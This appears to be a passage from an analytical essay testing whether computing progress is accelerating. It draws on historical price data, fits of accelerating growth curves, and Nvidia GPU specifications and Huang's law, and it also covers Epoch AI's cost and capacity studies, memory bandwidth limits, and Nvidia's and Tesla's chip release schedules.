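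The table converts the growth rates in both studies into the time the price took to halve. Rows up to 2006 compare the typical machine of one period with that of the next, and the last three rows cover only processors.

| Period | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|
| Manual calculation to late 19th century | 18 years |
| Late 19th century to 1900–39 | 63 years |
| 1900–39 to 1940s | 13 years |
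| 1940s to 1950s | 21 months |
| 1950s to 1960s | 19 months |
| 1960s to 1970s | 27 months |
| 1970s to 1980s | 29 months |
| 1980s to 1990s | 11 months |
| 1990s to 2000–06 | 14 months |
| 2000–05, processors | 19 months |
| 2005–15, processors | 40 months |
| 2015–22, processors | 21 years |

Nordhaus calls the jump around the Second World War the major surprise in his data. A statistical test puts the break at 1944, though it can't clearly distinguish that year from nearby ones. He found a second, smaller acceleration from 1985. Between the two, the price of computing took longer to halve.

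The 21-year figure in the last row is probably too pessimistic. It averages four benchmarks, and on one of them, the speed of single floating-point tasks, the price of computing rose after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand for AI and other heavy computing, along with shortages during the pandemic, may have pushed up the price of suitable chips. Without the floating-point benchmark, the price halves in a little under eight years, which is still far slower than before.

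In their summary, Coyle and Hampton write that the cost of computing has continued to decline rapidly and that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s. The second claim is hard to reconcile with their own estimates, in which the average rate of decline for processors more than halved after 2005. Adding graphics processors to the index makes the decline after 2015 faster, by an amount that depends heavily on their weight, but it barely changes the slowdown after 2005.

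### Fitting an accelerating curve

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) makes the most serious statistical case for acceleration. It analyses six measures of progress: storage per unit of volume, communication cable bandwidth, calculations per second, and each of these per dollar. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. The analysis includes only data points that set a new record, so each series follows the best technology available at the time.

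Nagy and colleagues' curve solves the feedback equation in the previous section, with −λ in place of p. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year. They found λ significantly below zero in all six series, so they rejected constant exponential growth.

This is consistent with the negative p implied by Bloom and colleagues' work on chip research. That estimate holds the number of researchers constant, whereas the historical series include the effects of more than a century of growing research and investment.

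However, rejecting a constant rate does not show that the rate keeps rising. Nagy and colleagues also fitted a model of two exponentials joined at a single break, each with a constant doubling time. On a score that penalises extra parameters, this model did better than the accelerating curve in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to show which is right. The two curves almost coincide within the data, but the accelerating curve implies that doubling times will continue to shrink, while the two-exponential model implies that they shrank once and then stopped.

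Nagy and colleagues object that if a model has one break, it is unclear why it should not have others, and that it would probably predict badly. Later prices support this objection, since Coyle and Hampton found further slowdowns after 2005 and 2015. But a smooth accelerating curve predicts those years even worse. The data behind the 2011 paper came from a collection published in 2006, too early to include most of the slowdown. Nagy and colleagues warned that curves fitted to past data may not predict future performance, and that the dates at which their curves reached infinity were too uncertain to be meaningful.

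### Joining technologies and choosing a start date

Kurzweil made a stronger claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. Under this double exponential, the growth rate rises by a fixed percentage each year, so doubling times keep shrinking but capacity never becomes infinite. He argued that whenever a technology approaches a barrier, people invent another that gets past it. Nagy and colleagues tested his curve, and it scored worse than theirs in four of the six series, again by small margins.

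Kurzweil sometimes defended his view with evidence that also fit the alternatives. When the researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed claims of exponential progress, Kurzweil replied that the multimillion-dollar computer he had used in 1967 ran at 250,000 instructions per second, while one he had recently bought for $2,000 ran at a billion. Rieber points out that Tuomi had never denied such gains or called progress linear, and was using "exponential" in the strict sense of a constant growth rate. Like Huang's comparison of Nvidia's hardware, Kurzweil's comparison gives only an average growth rate, so it can't show whether the rate was constant.

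Kurzweil's chart joins five families of computing technology since 1900 into one curve. The blog post *moores law over 125 years* (2023) defends this approach, arguing that a general capability such as computation can keep growing as one technology replaces another, even though each technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The post calls the result a "pure exponential", so even supporters of the joined curve disagree about whether it accelerates.

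Joining different technologies into one line is a reasonable way to measure how much computing people can get by any means. But it is a misleading test of whether processor generations are getting shorter, because the chart drops each technology once a better one overtakes it, and so omits the older technology's slowdown. In one updated version of Kurzweil's chart, the seven most recent points are all Nvidia graphics processors. The line continues upward partly because it has switched from general-purpose processors to chips for parallel work.

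The start date can matter even more. By Nordhaus's figures, the price of computing fell only about fivefold between manual arithmetic and the machines of 1900–39, and then about 670 billion-fold by 2000–06. A smooth curve through both periods has to bend upward. The bend is much weaker on a chart that starts in the 1950s, and the curve bends downward on one that starts in the 1990s.

The early data are also poor. Nordhaus found that estimates for the same early machine could differ by a factor of three, which is large compared with a fivefold change. Abacus speed is also hard to estimate because it depends on the user's skill. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese champion with an abacus completed additions in 75 seconds on average, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120. At that speed, the champion was about four and a half times as fast as manual calculation,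 but people with the lowest abacus licence were only about 10 per cent faster. Errors of this size make the pre-war growth rate very uncertain, but they are far too small to account for the break in the 1940s.

### Where the record fits the premise

The period from about 1985 to 2000 best matches the premise. The interval between nodes fell from three years to two, processor performance was doubling every 18 months by the end of the period, and the price of computing halved more than twice as fast as in the previous decade. Gordon Moore said in 2005 that doubling had, if anything, accelerated. That was true of the interval between nodes over the previous decade, but wrong if he meant the few years before 2005, when density was taking almost three years to double by Intel's own figures.

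But the premise is that each generation arrives sooner than the last, and in this period the interval between nodes shortened only once. Price declines did not steadily accelerate either. Within each of the two studies in the price table, consecutive periods can be compared, which gives seven comparisons from the 1950s onward. The halving time shortened in only two of them, once by just two months. The 1940s brought a much bigger acceleration, but it came from replacing mechanical calculators with electronic computers, before processor generations existed.

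The record of general-purpose processors after 2005 almost entirely contradicts the premise of accelerating progress. Clock speeds stopped rising, single-task performance took about three times as long to double as in the late 1990s, and after 2014 new process nodes also began to arrive later.

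## Measurements of AI chips

Improvement in general-purpose processors slowed after 2005, but the newest points on Kurzweil's chart are Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), which have improved much faster. AI chips are therefore the best remaining case for the premise. Their speed has clearly grown faster than Moore's law, and their speed per dollar has grown at roughly the same rate as Moore's law. Evidence that their progress is accelerating is much harder to find.

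### Eighteen years of Nvidia GPUs

The most thorough record is *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which compiles the specifications of 102 GPUs that Nvidia made for data centres between 2007 and 2025. It excludes gaming cards, which Nvidia designs for graphics rather than general computing.

The comparison uses theoretical peak speeds, meaning the speed a chip would reach if all its arithmetic units were busy at its highest clock frequency. Real programs run more slowly, partly because a GPU can hold that frequency only briefly before it gets too hot. However, Nvidia's specifications give or imply a peak speed for every chip, while no single benchmark covers the whole period.

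A GPU's speed also depends on how it stores numbers. A 16-bit number takes up half as much memory as a 32-bit one and can be processed by smaller circuits, but it holds only about three significant figures. AI models usually work at this precision, while many scientific simulations need 64 bits.

For each quantity Y, the team fitted the equation Y = αe^(βt), where t is time in years. The doubling time is ln 2 / β. The table shows the results for all the GPUs and for the best-performing GPU of each year.

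| Quantity | Doubling time, all GPUs (years) | Doubling time, best GPU of each year (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| 32-bit speed | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 64-bit speed | 2.05 to 3.79 | 2.0 |
| Memory capacity | 3.29 | 2.66 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 | 2.68 |
| Price at launch | 5.03 | 3.39 |
| Power | 15 | 8.45 |

The range for 64-bit speed separates GPUs with many 64-bit units, which improved faster, from those with few.

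At 16 bits, the chips improved much faster than the two-year doubling in Moore's law. The best GPUs improved by 68.7 per cent a year, almost as fast as Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. At 64 bits, they did no better than Moore's law, and Nvidia's best GPUs have become slower since 2022. Del Sozzo and colleagues think Nvidia reassigned transistors from 64-bit arithmetic to the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. If so, some of the gain for AI came at the expense of scientific users, and Nvidia can't repeat that part of the gain with the same transistors.

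These results do not test whether progress accelerated, because the fitted equation allows only one growth rate for the whole period. A closer look at the 16-bit series suggests that much of the growth came in a single jump. Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, and in 2017 it added Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers in one operation. Together they raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. (Older GPUs had no 16-bit circuits, so the series uses their 32-bit speed.)

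Growth of 62.3 per cent a year, the rate for all GPUs, multiplies speed by about 6,100 over 18 years. Without the tenfold jump, speed would have grown by a factor of about 610, doubling every 1.9 years. This calculation is rough, since Nvidia would have found some other use for the transistors, but it suggests that a one-off change in design accounts for most of the lead over Moore's law.

Speed per watt grew almost as fast as speed because power use rose slowly. For the best GPUs, 16-bit operations per watt doubled every 1.57 years, the same rate Jonathan Koomey found for computers in general before 2000.

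Speed per dollar grew more slowly because the chips also became more expensive. Across the whole sample, 16-bit speed per dollar rose by 40.8 per cent a year, doubling every 2.0 years, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law. At 32 bits, it doubled about every two and a half years. The price data are patchy, however, because Nvidia rarely publishes official prices for these GPUs and large customers negotiate their own. About a third of the GPUs had to be left out.

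Other studies give lower growth rates for speed. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier studied about 170 devices from several manufacturers, treating Tensor Cores as a separate series, and found that 16-bit speed was growing by 36 per cent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that this method gives too much weight to chips few people use, and that Tensor Cores belong in the same series because they take up space on the chip that ordinary cores could use. Their argument is a good reason to prefer their figure for the hardware that most AI developers buy.

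The studies agree much more closely on cost. Epoch found that 32-bit speed per dollar grew 30 per cent a year, compared with 31 per cent in the MIT data. The economist Martin Baily and colleagues found that the cost of computing fell about 24 per cent a year, equivalent to a 32 per cent rise in speed per dollar.

A sample from one company can also mislead. In 2017 Nvidia's best GPU was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's at 16-bit precision, but by 2025 AMD's was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's. AMD's speed grew by a factor 5.7 times as large as Nvidia's. Some of AMD's growth was catching up, like Intel's faster schedule in the 1990s, so it is weak evidence of how fast the leading chips can improve.

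### Huang's law

Nvidia itself reports much faster progress. Huang's law, named after Jensen Huang, tracks the peak speed of the company's GPUs for AI. The version Nvidia presented at the Computex trade show in 2024 runs from the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion operations per second, to the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion, a gain of about a thousandfold in eight years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues convert Huang's law into growth of 138 per cent a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years. Their own highest estimate for 16-bit speed is 73 per cent a year, so Huang's law overstates annual growth nearly twofold. Over eight years, growth of 73 per cent a year gives an 80-fold gain, compared with about 1,000-fold at 138 per cent.

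The main problem is that the P100's speed is for operations on 16-bit numbers and the B200's is for operations on 4-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the peak speed, so the change of format accounts for a factor of about four. The B200 figure also assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles peak speed by skipping zeros. It requires at least two of every four numbers to be zero, which is not true of every model.

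The table removes these differences one at a time. Its last row also adjusts for the B200 having two pieces of silicon, or dies, in one package.

| Comparison of the P100 with the B200 | Gain in eight years | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's comparison | 1,053× | 9.6 |
| Without sparsity | 526× | 10.6 |
| At 16 bits, without sparsity | 132× | 13.6 |
| At 16 bits, without sparsity, per die | 66× | 15.9 |

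Even the per-die figure is well above the 16-fold increase that Moore's law gives over eight years. But it is higher because the comparison starts with the P100, released the year before Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores. The comparison also uses only five GPUs or GPU designs, too few to show whether the growth rate changed.

Huang's law is a somewhat fair description of the past, since someone whose model works well with 4-bit numbers does get the extra speed. The case against using it as a forecast is much stronger, because number formats can't keep shrinking.

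### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, explained a similar gain at the Hot Chips conference in 2023, a thousandfold increase over ten years in the speed of a single Nvidia GPU at AI inference. He attributed a factor of 16 to number formats, 12.5 to specialised instructions, 2.5 to better manufacturing processes and 2 to sparsity.

Shrinking numbers from 32 bits to 8 should cut the work of multiplying them to about a sixteenth, because long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. The data to be moved and stored shrinks only to a quarter, which is one reason why halving the number of bits usually doubles a GPU's speed instead of quadrupling it. How much of the speedup is attributed to number formats rather than other sources therefore depends partly on the method of counting.

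Number formats cannot shrink much further. The B200 already works with 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. Two more halvings would leave a single bit. By the usual rule that each halving doubles speed, they would make GPUs at most four times as fast, and they would reduce accuracy. The software that converts a model to a smaller format also adds some work.

Specialised instructions reduce the overhead of arithmetic. A processor has to fetch and decode every instruction and find the numbers it applies to. If the instruction performs only one multiplication and one addition, this overhead can use far more energy than the calculation itself. A first-generation Tensor Core performs 64 such pairs of operations per clock cycle, so each pair carries much less overhead.

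This method has diminishing returns. Once overhead uses only a fifth of the energy, eliminating it would allow only 25 per cent more calculations for the same power. Designers may find other common AI operations to speed up with special circuits, but they have already done this for the most important one, matrix multiplication.

The speedup from sparsity is similarly hard to repeat. A chip that kept one number in every four, instead of two in every four, could double its peak speed again, but only for models that still work with three-quarters of those numbers set to zero.

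Manufacturing can keep improving, but Dally's factor of 2.5 in a decade is a doubling only every 7.6 years. The factor is far below the 32-fold increase in transistors that Moore's law would predict, presumably because he counted the improvement in performance, not transistors. His other factors also include part of the benefit of extra transistors, since Nvidia needed them to build the Tensor Cores.

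Nvidia can also put more silicon into each GPU. Its dies are already close to the largest that chipmaking machines can print, so newer GPUs combine several. A package with twice as many dies can be twice as fast, but it needs more silicon and power, so speed per dollar and per watt improve much less. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the growth rates they measured will continue, because many of the improvements may soon give diminishing returns.

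### What buyers got for their money

In a 2026 study of 24 types of AI chip sold since 2023, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all the chips sold each quarter by the total amount buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. This gives widely used chips more weight than chips that hardly anyone buys, whereas a comparison of specification sheets weights them equally.

It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that runs twice as fast only because its numbers are half as long therefore scores no higher, which removes the main fault of Huang's law.

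AI chips' performance per dollar grew by about 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 per cent interval is 36 to 66 per cent a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years. Moore's two-year doubling, equivalent to 41 per cent a year, lies within this interval, so the study's estimate is not clearly different from Moore's law.

The average also covers two very different periods. Performance per dollar grew only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. Taken alone, these rates suggest a dramatic acceleration. The table, calculated from Epoch's figures for each type of chip, gives performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. The third column gives the share of spending that went to GB200 and GB300 GPUs, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

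| Quarter | Performance per dollar | Share spent on Blackwell | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 0.94 | 0% | +5% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% | +3% |
| Q3 2024 | 1.03 | 0% | +6% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% | +25% |
| Q1 2025 | 1.60 | 47% | +24% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% | +22% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 72% | +16% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% | +2% |

Performance per dollar rose quickly while buyers were switching to Blackwell, then almost stopped rising. The last quarter was unusually weak, partly because less money went to a Google TPU that offers very good value. Still, we should expect this overall pattern from a single new generation, because once most of the money goes to the new chips, the average can't rise much further until better ones arrive.

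A simplified example shows why this can look like acceleration. Suppose that every two years a new generation doubles performance per dollar, and buyers take a year to switch to it. Average performance per dollar stays flat for a year, doubles in the next and goes flat again. Growth appears to jump from zero to 100 per cent a year in data from the first two years, and to collapse in data from the second and third. Over the long run, the average doubles every two years. To find out whether progress is accelerating, we would need to compare several complete steps.

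Epoch AI's data cover only parts of two steps between chip generations. An H100 gave about 28 per cent more performance per dollar than the A100 it replaced, while a GB200 gives about 75 per cent more than an H100, and a GB300 about 130 per cent more. The clearly larger second step is the best evidence for acceleration in the study, but a longer comparison does not support acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was in 2016, which is a doubling every 1.7 years over nine years, the same as the average since 2023.

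The GB300's advantage also seems to depend on measuring it at 4 bits. On the closely related B300, switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers makes operations 3.1 times as fast, rather than the usual two, so speed multiplied by the number of bits is 56 per cent higher at 4 bits than at 8. If Epoch used the 4-bit figure for the GB300, as its results suggest, the chip would be worse value than the GB200 for someone who needs 8 bits.

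Epoch's prices for Google's and Amazon's chips are close to what those companies pay to have them made, whereas its prices for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's large profit margin. As a result, Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9, two and a half times as high as the GB300. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, buyers could get much more performance per dollar even without a new generation of chips, but that gain would be hard to repeat.

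### The memory bottleneck

A chip often can't get the numbers it needs as fast as it can process them, though all these measures assume that it can. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second, has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed, a problem engineers call the memory wall. In the MIT data, the number of 16-bit operations a GPU can perform for each byte it reads rose by 32.5 per cent a year, or about 160-fold over 18 years. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, also found that memory bandwidth grew more slowly, doubling every 4.1 years while computing speed doubled every 2.3.

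The memory bottleneck is particularly severe when a language model writes text. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), each stored in 8 bits, and runs on a chip that can read 5 terabytes per second and perform 4,000 trillion operations per second. To produce one token, the chip reads every parameter, which takes 20 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, takes only 0.05 milliseconds, so doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would make almost no difference.

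An operator can make better use of the chip by serving many users together, because the chip can apply each parameter to all their requests after reading it once. In this example, 400 users would keep the arithmetic units as busy as the memory.

But each user also has a cache, which stores intermediate results from the earlier text so that the system doesn't have to process it again. Users with different conversations can't share a cache. If each cache held 10 gigabytes, 400 of them would need 4 terabytes of memory, while a B300 has 270 gigabytes. Reading them all would take 800 milliseconds per token, so the arithmetic units would again be idle most of the time.

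AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, make this worse because they build up very long histories and reuse most of them at every step. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calls serving agents "inherently a systems problem", because operators have to move caches between chips and into slower memory when the fast memory is full.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) increases bandwidth by stacking memory chips close to the processor. When Nvidia adopted it in 2016, the company's best memory bandwidth more than doubled from one GPU design to the next. Smaller number formats fit more numbers into each byte, so the same bandwidth carries more of them, but further gains depend on formats continuing to shrink.

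Buyers can also get more bandwidth by buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year, far faster than the bandwidth of individual chips. It also found that AI chips used over 90 per cent of HBM production in 2025. Further growth will therefore need new production capacity. HBM prices rose sharply in early 2026, and in May a headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put memory at nearly two-thirds of AI chips' component costs. If memory stays this expensive, faster arithmetic will do less to lower the cost of running AI.

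### Capacity for running agents

Epoch's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, estimates how many requests from agents a chip can serve at once, given its computing speed, memory capacity, bandwidth and connections to other chips. Each modeled request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the Russian technology site iXBT's account of the study, gives a 90 per cent interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the first figure. The figures compare all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 shows the average unit of computing capacity could serve about 1.8 times as many agents as a year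 earlier. Most of the growth therefore came from buying more chips, and the rest from the change in the mix of chips.

Blackwell was again the main reason. By mid-2026 it provided about 73 per cent of the estimated capacity for agents but only half of the peak computing capacity. In Epoch's model, a GB300 can serve eight times as many agents as an H200, a late version of the H100 with more memory. The GB300's advantage in 8-bit speed is much smaller.

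NVIDIA claims a larger gain, with up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 on a benchmark called AA-AgentPerf. This figure is a vendor's best case under particular speed requirements, and it measures agents per unit of power rather than per chip. The benchmark's requests average only about 27,000 tokens. Epoch's estimate is lower but probably still too high for actual use, because the index does not account for how well software uses the hardware. When Epoch checked the index against the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput.

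The 4.6-fold growth in total capacity for agents is unlikely to mark the start of a lasting acceleration. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If the capacity sold kept growing at that rate, growth in the total would fall to about 3.6-fold in the following year and then approach 3.3-fold. Epoch also expects a smaller gain from the next generation of chips. In its model, Nvidia's planned Vera Rubin VR200 has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, which has eight times the capacity of an H200.

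## Company roadmaps and the time a chip takes

Nvidia's Vera Rubin is part of a release schedule that resembles the premise of accelerating processor generations. Nvidia used to release a new data-centre GPU about every two years, and in late 2023 it began planning one every year. In January 2026 Elon Musk set Tesla's chip designers a target of nine months. These are the closest real cases, but Nvidia's new architectures still arrive about two years apart, and Tesla has not yet delivered a chip on its new schedule.

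### Nvidia's yearly releases

| Architecture | Announced | First production shipments | Months between announcements | Months between shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | March 2022 | August–October 2022 | 22 | – |
| Blackwell | March 2024 | November 2024–January 2025 | 24 | about 27 |
| Rubin | January 2026 | August–October 2026 | 22 | about 21 |
| Feynman | planned for 2028 | – | – | – |

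Measured by announcements, the interval has barely moved. The five intervals since the P100 of 2016 are 13, 36, 22, 24 and 22 months.

Shipping dates are better evidence than announcement dates, since a company can announce a chip whenever it likes. Nvidia first named Rubin in June 2024, before Blackwell was on sale. The interval between shipments shortened by about six months, though this is a rough figure because the dates are known only to the quarter. But Blackwell shipped late because too few of the chips worked, and Nvidia had to change one of the masks, the stencils used to print a chip's patterns. If Blackwell had shipped one quarter earlier, both intervals would have been about 24 months.

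Nvidia keeps to yearly releases by selling an improved version of each architecture in the year between new ones: the H200 in 2024, Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027. This is close to Intel's old tick-tock schedule. The improved versions are smaller steps than new architectures. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but is no faster at arithmetic, and by Epoch AI's figures the GB300 gives about 31 per cent more performance per dollar than the GB200.

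Even this schedule is hard to keep. Nvidia designed a new rack called Kyber to hold 144 Rubin Ultra chips. In July 2026, three months after Jensen Huang had shown Kyber on stage, SemiAnalysis reported that it had slipped by more than 12 months to 2028 (The News International, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, 2026). *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributes the delay to a problem with a large circuit board inside the rack. Nvidia dropped a stopgap design after customers objected. The company replied that its roadmap was intact, but Huang did not address the Kyber report (Shilov, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, 2026). The chips could still ship on time in the older rack, so the system is delayed but not necessarily the processor.

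There are also doubts about Rubin itself, though Nvidia's results make a serious delay unlikely. In November 2026 the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈* reported industry talk that a shortage of HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, had pushed large-scale shipments into the first half of 2027. But Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which Nvidia called the fastest start in its history. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) adds that Nvidia expects its profit margin to fall the next quarter as Rubin shipments grow. Still, $20 billion was less than a fifth of data-centre revenue, so most customers were receiving older chips.

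The same Taiwanese report contains the best evidence that Nvidia has sped something up. Suppliers of circuit-board materials and optical parts used to face a major generation change about every three years, but under pressure from Huang they now face one about every year and a half. If that is right, the interval halved, much as the interval between process nodes fell from three years to two after chipmakers agreed on a faster roadmap. This is a single speedup, though, and it may depend on Huang, who resigned in November 2026. His interim successor, Colette Kress, said in Nvidia's results that the roadmap was on track.

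### Tesla's nine-month target

Tesla designs the chips that run its driver-assistance software and its Optimus humanoid robots. Its third-generation car computer appeared in 2019 and its fourth, now called AI4, in 2023. In a recruitment post in January 2026, Musk wrote that the AI5 design was almost done, that AI6 was in its early stages and that Tesla was "aiming for a 9 month design cycle" for the generations after that.

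Musk's nine-month figure could mean a new chip generation every nine months or nine months of design work per chip. Chang, Yang and Chen took it to mean the first in *Tesla accelerates AI chip development even with safety and software challenges*. Outlook Business' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Confirms AI5 Chip Design Nears Completion* gives another of his targets, a new chip in volume production every 12 months.

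AI5 shows how far off such targets can be. In June 2024 Musk expected the chip towards the end of 2025. In July 2025 he said the design was finished, but Electrek's *Elon Musk says Tesla ‘almost done’ with AI5 design* points out that six months later he called it only "almost done". By then Tesla had already delayed volume production to mid-2027. Musk announced in April 2026 that the design had gone to the manufacturers, nine months after he first called it finished. He wants the whole design cycle for later chips to take nine months.

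TSMC and Samsung will both make AI5, but each needs its own version because their factories turn a design into a physical chip differently. Musk's April announcement reportedly concerned TSMC's version. The Korea Times' *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (2026) reports that a Samsung engineer said in July, in a LinkedIn post he later deleted, that Samsung's version was ready too.

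Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026) reports that AI5 was in pilot production by late November and that Musk had decided to put it in Optimus robots while cars stayed on AI4. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, he forecast volume production for the second quarter of 2027, about a year and a half later than he had forecast in 2024, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026). Motori Magazine's *Tesla AI5 a Optimus, auto ferme ad AI4* cites unconfirmed estimates from Taiwanese suppliers that the first deliveries for Optimus will be only thousands of chips and that there will be too few for cars before 2028.

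Musk also abandoned AI4.5, an intermediate generation of chip planned for Tesla's cars, according to two unnamed people cited in The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* in December. The reason was reportedly memory bandwidth, which also limits AI chips in data centres.

AI6 will be the first real test of the nine-month target. *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026), from the Russian site ServerNews, reports that AI6 is expected in 2029 or 2030, roughly two to three and a half years after AI5. That gap would be shorter than the four years between Tesla's earlier generations, but still much longer than nine months.

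### From design to data centre

A chip starts as a plan of what it should do and how its parts will work together. Engineers write this plan in a hardware description language, which resembles computer code, and software converts it into a network of logic circuits. The engineers then decide where each circuit goes and how wires connect them. The result is a file giving the exact shapes on every layer of the chip.

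Engineers verify the design throughout, using simulations to check that it does what it should, because a mistake found in simulation takes hours or days to fix, while one found in finished silicon can delay the chip by months. Some mistakes still get through. In a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, only 14 per cent of chip projects got a fully working chip at the first attempt.

Sending the finished file to the factory is called tape-out. The factory makes masks from it and uses them to build the circuits on silicon wafers, layer by layer. Another plant cuts the wafers into dies, packages them (with stacks of memory, for most AI accelerators) and tests them. The customer checks the first samples before ordering volume production. Assembly companies then build the chips into racks, and data-centre operators install the racks.

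Companies publish few durations for single steps, so the table combines industry figures with particular chips.

| Step | Duration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | up to 11 months | Google's first TPU |
| Design and verification | at least 22 months | Tesla's AI5, from Musk's 2024 forecast to tape-out |
| Wafer fabrication | 12 weeks on average, 14 to 20 for advanced chips | Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 |
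| Packaging and testing | about 6 weeks | Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 |
| Tape-out to volume production | 12 to 14 months | Tesla's AI5, if it keeps to schedule |
| Installation in an existing data centre | about 1 month | Nvidia's Rubin |
| Construction of a very large data centre | 2.1 years | Epoch AI |

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi et al., 2017) reports that Google designed, verified, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months. Subtracting an average of 18 weeks for fabrication, packaging and testing gives the TPU figure of about 11 months. The TPU was a fairly simple chip on an old process node, so the figure shows how fast a team can work in a hurry rather than how long a leading GPU takes.

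Fabrication, packaging and testing take five or six months, and a chip has to go through them at least twice, once for samples and again for the production run. That accounts for ten to twelve of the 12 to 14 months between AI5's tape-out and volume production. A serious fault in the samples would add another pass. Since AI5 will spend longer than nine months in this stage alone, a nine-month cycle could only be the interval between chips, even if AI5's successors needed no design work.

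Installation has become faster. Large cloud companies brought Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took, according to Nvidia's figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If the figures are right, this takes only about a month off a path of two or three years, and it assumes that the building is ready. A gigawatt-scale data centre, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Operators therefore have to start building before they can buy the chips that will go inside.

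### Overlapping projects and smaller steps

Three design teams working in parallel can release a chip every 12 months even if each chip takes 36 months, and a fourth team would shorten the interval to nine months. The time between releases is the time each chip takes divided by the number of projects under way.

A company that started with one team and kept adding more could shorten the gap between releases to 18 months, then 12, then 9, then 7.2. Its chip generations would seem to be getting shorter from the release dates alone, although every chip still took 36 months to develop. Overlapping designs also delay the use of lessons from customers. At a nine-month cadence, four designs are under way at once, so by the time customers start using one chip, the next three are already partly finished. The fourth chip after it is the first that engineers can design from the beginning using what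 they learned from those customers.

More frequent releases also don't necessarily mean faster progress. The table compares a company that improves its chips 1.3-fold every nine months with one that improves them threefold every two years.

| | 1.3 times every 9 months | 3 times every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement per year | 1.42 times | 1.73 times |
| Doubling time | 23.8 months | 15.1 months |
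| Improvement after six years | 8.2 times | 27 times |

The first company releases a generation every nine months, or eight in six years, and only just keeps up with Moore's law. The second releases only three in that time, yet its chips end up more than three times as good as the first company's. To match them, the first company would have to make each generation 1.51 times as good as the last.

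A faster cadence helps buyers a little even if the technology improves no faster. When releases come every two years, the newest chip on sale is a year old on average, and when they come every year it is six months old. At 1.73-fold improvement a year, a design six months newer is about 32 per cent better. Buyers get this gain once, when the cadence changes, and growth then continues at the old rate.

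Tesla's projected rate of improvement depends heavily on the size of each step. Musk has said that AI6 would be about twice as fast as AI5. That would be a 2.5-fold improvement a year if AI6 followed nine months after AI5, but only 1.32-fold if it took two and a half years. Newer figures imply faster progress. *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Tesla's November roadmap lists AI6 at 80 times the computing performance of AI4. At the December meeting, the figure for AI5 was about ten times AI4. AI6 would then be about eight times as fast as AI5, or 2.3-fold a year over two and a half years. However, the 80 may simply double Musk's older claim that AI5 would be 40 times as fast as AI4. All these figures are company projections for chips that nobody outside Tesla has been able to measure.

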